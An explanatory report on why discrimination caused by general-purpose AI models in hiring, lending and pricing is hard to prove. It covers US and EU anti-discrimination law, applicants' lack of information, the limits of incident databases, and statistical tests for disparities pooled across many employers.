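# Evidencing discrimination harms from general-purpose AI: why proof is difficult and how it affects enforcement

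## What a discrimination claim must show, and what general-purpose AI changes

Discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, insurers and others to disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability. An employer can now use the same kind of language model that runs a consumer chatbot to rank job applicants. If the model tends to rank one group lower than another, applicants from the lower-ranked group may have a legal claim, but they must prove it under rules that legislators and judges originally developed for written exams and diploma requirements.

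### The model, its provider and its deployers

The EU's AI Act has usable definitions of the technology and the parties. *Article 3*, on the European Commission's website, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can be built into many different products. Its provider is the organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether free or paid. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* confirms that the EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act left these definitions unchanged.

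Under the Act, a deployer uses a "system", not a bare model. An employer that pastes résumés into a chatbot is a deployer, and so is one that buys recruitment software running on the same model. The Act calls the company selling that software a "downstream provider", but *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) counts companies that build a model into an application as deployers. A rejected applicant may be dealing with three organisations (the employer, the software company and the model's developer), each holding a different part of the evidence.

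### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The main US statute on employment discrimination is *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) helps to enforce. It covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin; other statutes cover age and disability.

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. An employer commits it if it tells a model in the prompt (the instructions sent with each request) to rank women below men. The characteristic need only be "a motivating factor" in the decision, even if the employer also had other reasons. Business necessity is not a defense to intentional discrimination.

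Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The U.S. Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high-school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that a practice that excludes a protected group is unlawful regardless of intent if the employer cannot show that it relates to job performance. The ruling did not prohibit testing as such.

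A language model can produce cases that don't fit neatly into either category. Suppose it scores a résumé lower when the name suggests a Black applicant, though nobody at the employer asked for this or knows about it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a doctoral thesis in computer science, uses "disparate treatment" for models whose internal logic depends on group membership, directly or through proxies. A US lawyer would want to know about the employer's intent. An engineer can therefore see the test result as proof of disparate treatment, while a court sees it only as the start of a disparate-impact case.

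### The order of proof

A disparate-impact case under Title VII has three steps, according to the published summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The claimant first makes out a prima facie case, the initial showing that obliges the employer to answer. The employer then defends the practice, and the claimant may still win by pointing to a better one.

To make a prima facie case, the claimant must demonstrate that the employer uses "a particular employment practice" and that this practice causes the disparity. The statute defines "demonstrate" as both producing the evidence and persuading the court. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, recounts the history of this requirement. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that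 the cannery jobs went mostly to non-white workers and the better jobs mostly to white ones. The Supreme Court held that these figures were not enough, because many innocent causes can produce such an imbalance, and that the workers had to isolate the specific hiring practice responsible.

Congress made one exception to this. If the claimant can show that the elements of a decision-making process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. That exception could matter a good deal for AI, since a ranking results from a model, a prompt, a cut-off and perhaps a recruiter's review. But a defendant can reply that these parts are separable, since someone could rerun the same applications with a different prompt or without the recruiter.

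Once the claimant has shown causation, the employer must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The employer does not have to justify the practice if it shows that the practice did not cause the disparity. *Wards Cove* had left the burden of persuasion on justification with the workers, and Congress moved it to the employer in 1991. Title VII does not define "job related" or "business necessity", and the Office of Legal Counsel now argues for a reading much more favourable to employers.

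If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still point to a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the employer's legitimate needs with a smaller disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. For a ranking model, this might be a different prompt, a different model or a human reader. People discriminate too, so a human reader is not automatically the better option, and the comparison has to be with the recruiters the employer would really use.

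European law has the same two ideas, called direct and indirect discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) explains in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that indirect discrimination requires no intent. The victim must show that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately affects a protected group. The practice is then unlawful unless the defendant has an objective justification, which requires a legitimate aim pursued by reasonably proportionate means.

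### Biased output, disparity, harm and unlawful discrimination

A claimant has to distinguish four things that people often confuse. A biased output is a score, ranking or piece of text that changes with a signal of a protected characteristic when nothing relevant has changed. A disparity in outcomes is a difference between groups in what happens to them, usually in their selection rates (the share of a group's applicants who receive the favourable outcome). Harm to a person means that an identifiable individual lost something she would otherwise have had, such as an interview or a loan. Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion about a particular defendant that depends on the facts, the statute, the justification and sometimes the motive.

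Any of these can occur without the others. If a recruiter ignores a model's biased ranking, the ranking has no effect. Biases can also cancel out. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the overall rates are equal while individual members of the group gain or lose. Conversely, a model may produce a disparity because it relies on a factor, such as education, on which the groups differ. Whether that is acceptable depends on the job and cannot be judged from the percentages alone.

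An employer can also break the law without harming an applicant's chances of getting the job. A model may mark a woman down for her sex when she would have been rejected anyway because the other candidates were much stronger. If the employer meant to disfavour women, it has still violated Title VII under the motivating-factor rule.

*Ricci* shows the opposite problem, a clear disparity without liability. White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the fire department discarded the results, fearing a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that the department had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a claim, and that discarding the results because of race was itself disparate treatment. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust scores or set different cut-offs on employment-related tests by race or sex. So an employer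 that notices a disparity in an AI ranking cannot safely assume that the disparity is unlawful, and cannot remove it by adding points to one group's scores.

Different evidence is relevant to each of these. In the table below, a matched-input test means giving a model inputs that differ only in a signal of a protected characteristic and comparing the outputs.

| Evidence | What it can reach | What it leaves open |
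|---|---|---|
| Matched-input test of the model | Biased output | Whether any deployer's decisions followed the output |
| Selection rates from a deployer's records | Disparity in outcomes | The cause, and whether the job justifies it |
| The file on one decision: application, prompt, output, what the recruiter did | Harm to a person, if it shows that she would otherwise have succeeded | Whether others in the group fared the same way |
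| Prompts, emails and instructions that reveal a motive | Unlawful discrimination, as disparate treatment | How many people it affected |
| A study of whether the ranking predicts job performance | The justification, and so part of unlawful discrimination | Whether there was a disparity to justify |

A disparate-impact claim needs several of these at once, but research on AI bias has mostly supplied the kind in the top row. Raman and colleagues observe that much work on fairness in generative AI examines how models portray groups, which may not capture what happens when an organisation uses a model. Their example is speech recognition, which performs worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English. That finding is about outputs. The errors affect someone's liberty only if a court relies on a faulty transcript, and showing that it did requires the court's records.

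### A hiring test and a general-purpose model

Disparate-impact claims have traditionally challenged a test designed for a particular purpose, such as the exam New Haven used to decide promotions in its fire department. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes an early computerised case in which a British medical school in the 1980s sorted applicants with a program based on its own past admissions. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background because the staff who made the earlier decisions had done so. Everything an investigator needed (the old files, the program and the list of who got in) concerned one school and one decision.

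US regulators built their approach around tests of this sort. In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. According to a June 2026 commentary on Mondaq, this means in practice that the employer must carry out a formal validation study to show that the procedure is job-related. Such a study might check whether people who score well on the test later do the job well. The guidelines may not last. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. Even if the guidelines are withdrawn, the underlying question would remain. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a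 former chair of the EEOC, asks of any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

Nobody can answer that question about a general-purpose model on its own, because the model is not built for one particular use. The AI Act defines the "intended purpose" of an AI system as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, but it defines a general-purpose model by the absence of any single use. Raman and colleagues point out that many of a model's tasks may be unforeseen when its developers build it. They therefore decline to prescribe what a fair outcome would be, and instead ask providers and deployers to collect and disclose information. A provider could test its model for bias on a thousand sample résumés and still know little about how a hospital in Ohio will use it to shortlist nurses.

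The prompt sets the purpose for which a general-purpose model is used, and each deployer writes its own or takes one from a vendor. One employer might ask the model for "the strongest candidates" while another gives it a list of required certificates. They use the same model but probably two different selection procedures under Title VII, and evidence that one is job-related does not show that the other is. A recruiter can also rewrite the prompt without thinking of it as adopting a new employment test.

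A provider may replace its model several times during a lawsuit. A validation study of one version describes a later one only if the two behave alike on the task in question, which someone would have to check. Similarly, a claimant's test of today's model is weak evidence about a rejection two years ago unless the old version and the prompt used with it are still available.

Many providers sell direct access to their general-purpose models, so an outside researcher can often test the model behind an employer's ranking, which was rarely possible with a confidential exam. However, the researcher still lacks the employer's part of the procedure.

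Suppose 200 employers use the same model to rank applicants, and the model has some tendency to rank members of group B below members of group A, where the groups differ in a protected characteristic. Each employer receives 100 applicants from each group and interviews those near the top of its own list. A rejected applicant from group B would ordinarily sue the employer that turned her down, over that employer's practice, and the employer would defend its decision by discussing its own vacancy. Whether one employer's figures would reveal the tendency is a statistical question. The other employers' figures might help her, but they belong to companies she never applied to. All 200 employers use the provider's model, but she could not sue the provider under Title VII unless it counts as an employment agency or an employer's agent, and it would not normally know who got an interview.

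## Why affected people seldom learn of it

Discrimination law relies heavily on people to complain. A rejected applicant can sue the employer, but she first has to suspect that it treated her unfairly, and a rejection email gives her very little information to judge by.

### What an applicant would need to know

To discover discrimination, a person first has to know that there was something to lose. A rejected job applicant knows this, but someone who never saw the advertisement because an online system showed it to other people does not.

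A rejected applicant also has to know that the employer used AI. Where the law requires a notice, she may learn that software helped to rank the applications, but not how it assessed hers. She would need the model's score, the prompt and some idea of whether a recruiter read her application before rejecting it. A disparate-impact claim has to identify a particular practice, so knowing only that the employer used AI does little to support one.

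Then she needs a comparator, meaning someone outside her group with similar qualifications whom the employer treated better. An employee who misses a promotion often knows the colleague who got it, but an online applicant doesn't know who else applied or how qualified they were. Better treatment of a single comparator could also be a coincidence, so she would want the selection rates for each group. Usually only the employer or its software supplier can calculate these, and only with data on the applicants' race, sex or age.

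Suppose one of the 200 employers that use the same model interviews 12 people from group A and 8 from group B. Without the model's tendency to favor group A, it would have interviewed 10 from each. The employer sends the same email to everyone it rejects, 88 applicants from group A and 92 from group B. At least two of those 92 lost an interview because of the model, but the other 90 or so would have been rejected anyway. Even the employer's complete figures would not show which applicants lost an interview this way.

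Suing on a suspicion is difficult too. A US federal court can dismiss a complaint at the outset unless the facts in it make discrimination plausible. *Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) names three usual sources of such facts: direct evidence such as a biased email, knowledge of a comparator, and statistics from earlier lawsuits, journalists or regulators. An applicant who has none of these can't get the employer's records either. Claimants normally obtain those in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit at which each side can be made to hand over evidence, and a case has to survive dismissal to get that far. Some cases do survive. In 2024, the claimants in *Mobley v. Workday* defeated the first attempts by Workday, a supplier of recruitment software, to have their case dismissed.

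According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, a Reuters report from June 2026, virtually all Fortune 500 companies use AI tools in hiring, yet there has been little litigation over them. Experts gave two possible reasons: many applicants do not know when an employer uses AI, and suing over new technology is complicated. Both are plausible, though Reuters did not name the experts or offer data on how much either reason matters. There would also be few lawsuits if the tools rarely discriminated, so the small number is poor evidence of whether they do.

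### The information gap

A common proposal is to give claimants better access to evidence. The European Commission took this approach in its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew. Ziosi, Mökander and colleagues (2023) argued in *The EU AI Liability Directive (AILD)* that the proposal focused on the "liability gap", the difficulty of deciding who is responsible for harm from an AI system, when the "information gap" has to be closed first. The information gap is victims' lack of knowledge that an AI system was involved or that anyone discriminated against them. People who don't know they were harmed will not ask who caused it.

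Under the draft, a claimant could ask a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system only if she had first made all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant and could present facts and evidence that made her claim plausible. Ziosi and colleagues accept that such conditions discourage reckless litigation, but she could meet either one only if she already suspected discrimination.

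How likely people are to suspect discrimination depends on the kind of harm. Someone who is refused a loan may ask why. If an AI system systematically shows a woman advertisements for worse jobs than it shows men, she has received no refusal that would prompt her to ask. Telling her that she is dealing with an AI system would not help much, since she still would not know what it shows to men.

If one person suspects discrimination and can sue on behalf of the other victims, they can benefit without having noticed anything. This is plausible in hiring, where thousands of people receive rejections and a few will be suspicious enough to act. It is less plausible when people are never shown an advertisement, because there may be nobody who suspects enough to sue.

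Ziosi and colleagues proposed incentives for providers to share information about high-risk systems with trusted third parties, such as independent auditors, so that groups at higher risk of bias or error could be warned. Such a warning would at least give people a reason to ask questions, but it works best for a system with one known use. The provider of a general-purpose model could warn that the model tends to rank some résumés lower, but without its customers' records, the provider could not tell applicants which employers had relied on those rankings.

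### What incident databases record

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI, but their totals don't measure how often it happens. The AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from the public, lists 115 incidents under "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", about 12% of the 988 it has classified by type of risk. The category includes unfair portrayals of groups as well as unfair decisions about people, so the number of possible legal claims is smaller. Software assigned the categories, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* acknowledges that its related classification of 1,600 incidents has been spot-checked but not systematically validated.

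More recent additions to the database include very few cases about jobs or prices. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added from May to July 2026. Of these, 27 are mainly scams and impersonations, and only five are in the group for economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms. Two of the five are allegations that the company Eightfold secretly scored job applicants for employers and that Meta's AI-assisted layoffs fell disproportionately on employees on protected leave. The group also includes petrol prices, so fewer than five of its incidents are about discrimination.

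Atherton warns against reading these groupings as frequencies. The batch contains a large cluster of incidents from Kosovo because he noticed some election stories there and then worked backwards through the local press, so the cluster is not evidence that AI became more harmful in Kosovo. A similar search through employment tribunal decisions might produce a cluster of discrimination cases.

Incident counts also depend on how an incident is defined. By September 2026, the news-based monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened the monitor's reports for actual harm and merged duplicates, which left 6,129 incidents. Adding incidents from two other databases brought their total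 to 9,001 since 2016.

A single incident entry can also represent many people. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 12 entries from 2025 about chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total. An entry about a biased hiring tool could likewise represent one applicant or everyone who applied to a large company.

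The main reason that counts are not rates is that they mix three quantities, which Mengesha and colleagues separate: how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to be reported. In simplified form,

recorded harms = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded.

Suppose employers use AI to screen ten million applications. If one in 1,000 applicants suffers discrimination and one in 2,000 of those cases gets into a database, the database gains five cases. It also gains five if one in 10,000 applicants suffers discrimination and one in 200 of those cases gets in, even though there is only a tenth as much discrimination. A rising count doesn't necessarily mean that the rate of discrimination is rising, since employers may be using more AI.

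Probably only a small share of AI discrimination is recorded. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that a harm must pass first. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record that survives and pass it to someone who reports it. A database must then pick up the report, and the report must fall within its scope. A shocking chatbot reply can pass all of these filters in an afternoon because the user has a screenshot, but a rejected applicant usually does not detect the harm. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country, which databases are likely to miss. No claimant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. They expect bias cases that reach litigation to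 be somewhat more likely to be recorded.

Companies rarely disclose these incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that US-listed companies must make for investors, and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them, or 1.7%. For 82 discrimination incidents, the company had not previously listed AI discrimination as a risk, and it disclosed the risk or the incident afterwards in only one of these cases. These omissions may be lawful, because one person's lost interview is unlikely to matter to investors.

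The remaining source is journalism, but Atherton told Time that all the reporting worldwide is "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms". That fraction also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, points out that public attention to AI increases the number of reports, while individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. A biased ranking that might have been news in 2018 may not be now. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) found that some themes were receiving a shrinking share of coverage.

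Newer databases may not help identify discrimination. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) covers failures of AI agents but excludes non-generative systems that rank people or decide their eligibility. It states that it cannot support general claims about automated discrimination.

Incident databases can still show that a kind of harm has occurred and give lawyers and researchers a place to look. If someone has checked the entries, the total can also serve as a rough lower bound on the number of incidents. Courts and regulators cannot use it to determine what proportion of applicants a model disadvantages.

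### Pooling individual reports

A different kind of database would collect reports from individuals about one named system. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) illustrates the difference with an AI Incident Database entry on the New Orleans police, which covers their use of banned facial-recognition software but no particular mistake the software made. A database of individual reports would include such mistakes, and an analyst could look for groups that appear more often than expected.

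*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows when reports of problems can establish that a group is harmed more often than average. The method compares the group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who used the system. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a lender's applicants but 35% of the people who report a problem, which is 1.75 times its share of applicants. Its members might be more willing to report. But if they file at most 1.25 times as many reports per actual harm as the average applicant, they are harmed at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. In tests on mortgage decisions and on reports of vaccine side effects, the method identified groups already known to fare worse, using a fraction of the original data.

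The method suits this problem because no applicant has to know how the others fared, but its results depend on what people are asked to report. If the database asks for cases of discrimination, the method works only if people who suffered discrimination are more likely to report than people who did not. That may not be true when applicants cannot tell whether they were discriminated against. If the database asks only for rejections, everyone can report accurately, but differences in qualifications might explain any disparity between groups.

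The analyst also needs to know the make-up of the whole applicant pool, which employers seldom publish. The applicant needs to know which system to report, but with a general-purpose model she may know only the employer's name. Raman and colleagues recommend that providers disclose whom they supply, which would let an analyst group reports about different employers by model.

### Agents that hide the customer

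Customers' own use of AI may also remove evidence of discrimination. Mukherjee and Chang consider an AI agent, software that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, that shops without revealing whom it represents. It uses its own account, pays with a single-use card and has the goods sent to a parcel locker. A retailer that knows nothing about the customer cannot charge her more because of her race, or because of a proxy such as her postcode. But Mukherjee and Chang argue that she could not prove discrimination, because other customers would also shop through anonymous agents and the retailer's records would contain no groups to compare.

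If the retailer really does not know its customers' ethnicity, there is no disparate treatment to prove. The loss of records matters more for neutral practices. A retailer could add a fee for prepaid cards, which one ethnic group uses more than others, without knowing anyone's ethnicity. Its records would not show which group paid the fee most often.

The argument also assumes that the agent reveals nothing about the buyer. Mukherjee and Chang concede in a footnote that device fingerprints (settings that distinguish one device from another), payment data, a shipping address or links between sessions might defeat the anonymity. Other data could too, since people tend to choose a parcel locker near home, and purchases of religious foods or hair products can reveal a good deal about the buyer. Mukherjee and Chang also acknowledge that a model without access to a protected characteristic will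 use whatever data partly stand in for it. Partial anonymity could therefore be the worst arrangement for enforcement, because a pricing model would have enough signals to treat groups differently but a claimant would have too few records to show it. The article is a legal argument and does not measure how much information real agents reveal, so how often this would happen is an open question.

Some evidence would also remain. Customers know who they are and could volunteer their receipts, and the company that supplies the agent may have records. Mukherjee and Chang themselves suggest that agent providers might keep audit trails that only a judge could release. The agent could also discriminate. It has information about its customer, and if its underlying model is biased, it might search less carefully for some people than for others, while the retailer would see only that two agents had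 bought different things.

For now the argument applies mainly to shopping, because employers have to know whom they are hiring and US banks must verify their customers' identities. Even shops may refuse to deal with agents, because they profit from knowing their customers. Mukherjee and Chang expect the first users of agents to be wealthier and more technically skilled than average, which would leave everyone else as exposed to discriminatory pricing as before.

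## Measuring a disparity spread across many deployers

Suppose an applicant suspects discrimination at one of the 200 employers that share a model, and she obtains its interview figures. The employer interviewed 20 of its 100 applicants from group A and 15 of its 100 from group B. She now has to show that the gap is big enough to matter and unlikely to be due to chance, but the two usual tests lead to opposite conclusions.

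### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

The selection-rate ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one:

ratio = p_B / p_A = 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75

Under the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines (EEOC, 2024), federal enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but not a higher one. This employer's ratio is 0.75, which is below the threshold. A smaller gap can still count as evidence if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant.

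The four-fifths rule guides agencies and does not bind courts. Title VII contains no numerical threshold, and the Guidelines do not cover age or disability. The EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, including the rule. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected this for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The Office of Legal Counsel calls the Guidelines unlawful mainly because of the validation they demand from employers, and does not discuss the four-fifths rule. Lawyers could still calculate the ratio after a rescission, but it would no longer have an agency's endorsement.

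The other usual test, the two-proportion z-test, asks how easily luck could produce the gap:

z = (p_A − p_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants and p is the selection rate for both groups together, which is 35/200 = 0.175. The denominator is √(0.175 × 0.825 × 0.02) = 0.0537, so z = 0.05 / 0.0537 = 0.93. If the two groups had equal chances, luck would produce a gap at least this wide, in one direction or the other, about 35% of the time. The usual threshold is 5%, which corresponds to a z of 1.96. (For very small samples, statisticians prefer Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly.)

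Courts give this kind of test more weight than agencies' rules of thumb, though they have no single standard. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a jury selection case, the Supreme Court said that a social scientist would doubt that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations was due to chance, and lower courts have used that benchmark in employment cases. A claimant with few data points can lose for that reason alone. *Woefully thin statistics doom adverse impact claim*, a commentary by the law firm Constangy, describes a man who challenged a promotion process. The judge found his sample too small and noted that he had offered no expert to interpret the results.

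Very large samples cause the reverse problem. An employer with 20,000 applicants in each group that interviews 20% of one and 19% of the other has a ratio of 0.95, well above four-fifths, but a z of 2.5, which is statistically significant. *Disparate Statistics* (Tobia) reports that federal appeals courts are split on whether an impact as small as one percent is legally insignificant. A small employer will usually prefer to be judged by the z-test and a large one by the ratio. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) uses the term "fairness hacking" for this sort of choice, in which someone picks the metric that makes the algorithm look fair. European law offers fewer tests to choose from, and *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024) lists ambiguity about thresholds among the open problems for equality bodies, the public agencies that promote equal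 treatment.

### Why one employer's figures seldom settle it

A z of 0.93 does not show that the employer treats the groups equally. It may only mean that 200 applicants are too few. A test's power is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. The number of applicants needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

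where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 20% and 15%:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 900

This employer has 100 applicants per group, which gives the test a power of about 15%. If the model produced the same underlying gap at all 200 employers, about 30 would show a statistically significant difference. Whether an applicant had a statistical case would therefore depend largely on which employer had rejected her.

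At this size, the four-fifths rule makes the opposite error and flags differences that arise by chance. If both groups had a 17.5% chance of an interview at every employer, nearly half of the employers would still have a ratio below 0.8, against one group or the other. Ferrara notes more generally that a fixed threshold flags noise in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones. His alternative uses a relative of the z-test for large samples and Bayesian inference for small ones. It also defines a "no-power zone", in which there are too few data to show unfairness either way. Groups defined by a combination of characteristics easily fall into this zone, since an employer with 100 female applicants may have only six who are Black and over 50.

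One remedy is to wait, since the EEOC guidelines allow evidence from a longer period when the numbers are too small to be reliable. This employer would reach the 900 applicants per group after nine rounds of hiring, but by then it may have changed the model or the prompt several times.

### Adding the employers together

Together, the 200 employers have 20,000 applicants per group and interview 4,000 from group A and 3,000 from group B. The rates and the ratio are the same as before, but the denominator of the z-test shrinks to √(0.175 × 0.825 × 2/20,000) = 0.0038, and z rises to 13.2, which is too high for chance to be a plausible explanation.

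The Guidelines anticipate something like this. When an employer's own figures suggest adverse impact but are too few, the agencies may consider the procedure's effect when others used it "in the same manner in similar circumstances elsewhere". In 1978 that meant a printed test that several companies had bought. With a general-purpose model, a defendant would point to the different prompts and jobs. (Whether courts let applicants combine their claims is a separate matter, which *Mobley v. Workday* is testing.)

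There is also a statistical objection. Employers differ in how many people they interview, and the groups may not apply to them in equal numbers. In the table, half of the employers interview many of their applicants and half interview few.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Case 1: no employer has a gap** | | |
| Generous employers | 3,000 of 10,000 (30%) | 1,500 of 5,000 (30%) |
| Selective employers | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 1,500 of 15,000 (10%) |
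| All | 4,000 of 20,000 (20%) | 3,000 of 20,000 (15%) |
| **Case 2: every employer has a gap** | | |
| Generous employers | 3,000 of 10,000 (30%) | 3,750 of 15,000 (25%) |
| Selective employers | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 250 of 5,000 (5%) |
| All | 4,000 of 20,000 (20%) | 4,000 of 20,000 (20%) |

In case 1, every employer interviews the same share of each group, yet the pooled rates are still 20% and 15%, with the same z of 13.2. The whole gap comes from where people applied. In case 2, every employer interviews group B at a rate five points lower, yet the pooled gap is zero. Both cases are examples of Simpson's paradox. It cannot arise between employers in the running example, because each receives equal numbers of applicants from both groups, but real applicants are not spread so evenly. It could also arise within one employer if the groups applied for different jobs there.

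The standard answer is a stratified test, which compares applicants only with others who applied to the same employer, or better, for the same job, and then adds up the results. The usual version is the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test. For each employer, it calculates how many interviews group B would have received in proportion to its share of the applicants:

expected = interviews × (group B applicants / all applicants)

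At the first employer this is 35 × 100/200 = 17.5. Group B received 15, a shortfall of 2.5. Over 200 such employers the shortfall is 500 interviews. To judge whether luck could explain it, the test needs the variance at each employer, which with N applicants and m interviews is

V = n_A × n_B × m × (N − m) / [N² × (N − 1)]

or 7.26 here. The standard deviation of the total is √(200 × 7.26) = 38.1, so z = 500 / 38.1 = 13.1, almost exactly what simple pooling gave. In case 1 the stratified test gives a z of zero, and in case 2 it gives about 12.3, so it is right both times.

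The test adds up shortfalls, so if the model disfavours group B for nursing jobs and favours it for accounting jobs, the two may cancel out. An analyst should therefore check whether the gaps differ between strata. The test also does not adjust for qualifications. Ferrara's thesis includes a method for rankings that first removes whatever the applicants' observable features can explain, then tests whether group membership still predicts rank. That helps if the features are legitimate, such as a nursing licence, but removing the effect of a feature that is a proxy for race would hide the discrimination.

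Repeat applications are a less obvious source of error, because the calculation treats 40,000 applications as if they came from 40,000 people. If each person applies to ten of the employers and gets the same answer every time, the data contain a tenth as much independent information, and z falls from 13 to about 4. In the extreme case, the same 200 people apply to every employer and the model ranks them identically each time. The 40,000 applications then provide no more information about the groups than the first employer's 200 did, and the correct z is again 0.93. An analyst can correct for this only if they know which applications came from the same person.

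### Who could assemble the figures

Apart from that correction, the stratified test needs only the number of applicants and interviews for each of the two groups at each employer. Employers don't have to share names, résumés or prompts. But nobody has both the numbers and a reason to collect them.

Each employer has only its own figures. A company that sells recruitment software may hold records for hundreds of customers, including final decisions if recruiters enter them there, but a finding of bias would expose its product and its customers to lawsuits. The model's provider sees requests and responses but not interviews. Raman and colleagues want providers to disclose customer lists, which would be enough for the test if each customer added its four numbers. They also want to spare smaller organisations undue burdens, which is reasonable, but small employers' figures are the ones that cannot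 reveal a disparity until they are combined with other employers' figures.

A regulator is the natural candidate to measure such a disparity, but US regulators are moving towards collecting less demographic data. Since 1966 the EEOC has required companies with at least 100 employees to report the make-up of their workforce every year, and it has used the reports to set enforcement priorities and inform some investigations (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). In July 2026 its commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending them. The proposed rule covers the annual workforce report, known as the EEO-1, and five related reports (EEOC, 2026). Andrea Lucas, who chairs the agency, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify their workforces. Former Democratic commissioners said that the agency would lose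 a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination.

The loss is limited for this purpose. The reports count employees, not applicants, so nobody could calculate a selection rate from them. At most, the EEOC could use them to decide which employers to ask for more information.

Mittelstadt explains that the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives designated equality bodies access to the documentation it requires companies to keep, and lets them request technical tests if the documents are not enough. Those powers suit an investigation of one system. But documentation about a system doesn't show who got interviews at 200 companies, so an equality body might have to ask each employer separately for those records.

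### Missing data on protected characteristics

An employer can calculate even those four numbers only if it knows which group each applicant belongs to, and often it doesn't. Applicants can decline to say, and many do not want a prospective employer to know their ethnicity or that they have a disability. Employers also have reasons not to ask. Recruiters who can see the answers may be accused of using them, and a claimant's lawyer would request any table of selection rates by race.

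The Guidelines call for US employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affect each sex and the main racial and ethnic groups. Employers with many applicants may keep a sample. If an employer lacks the data and a group is under-represented in its workforce, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data. The Guidelines have no equivalent for age or disability. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, notes that in June 2026 the government renewed its approval of this record-keeping until June 2029, and advises federal contractors to treat it as fully in effect. But the EEOC plans to propose rescinding the record-keeping rules, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*.

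*EEOC proposes rescind all EEO reporting and recordkeeping requirements*, from the employers' law firm Littler, recommends that companies collect demographic information only voluntarily, keep it away from anyone making employment decisions, and analyse it in a privileged audit directed by a lawyer. Each of these steps is sensible for the employer, but voluntary collection leaves gaps that may not be random, and privilege can keep the audit's results from claimants.

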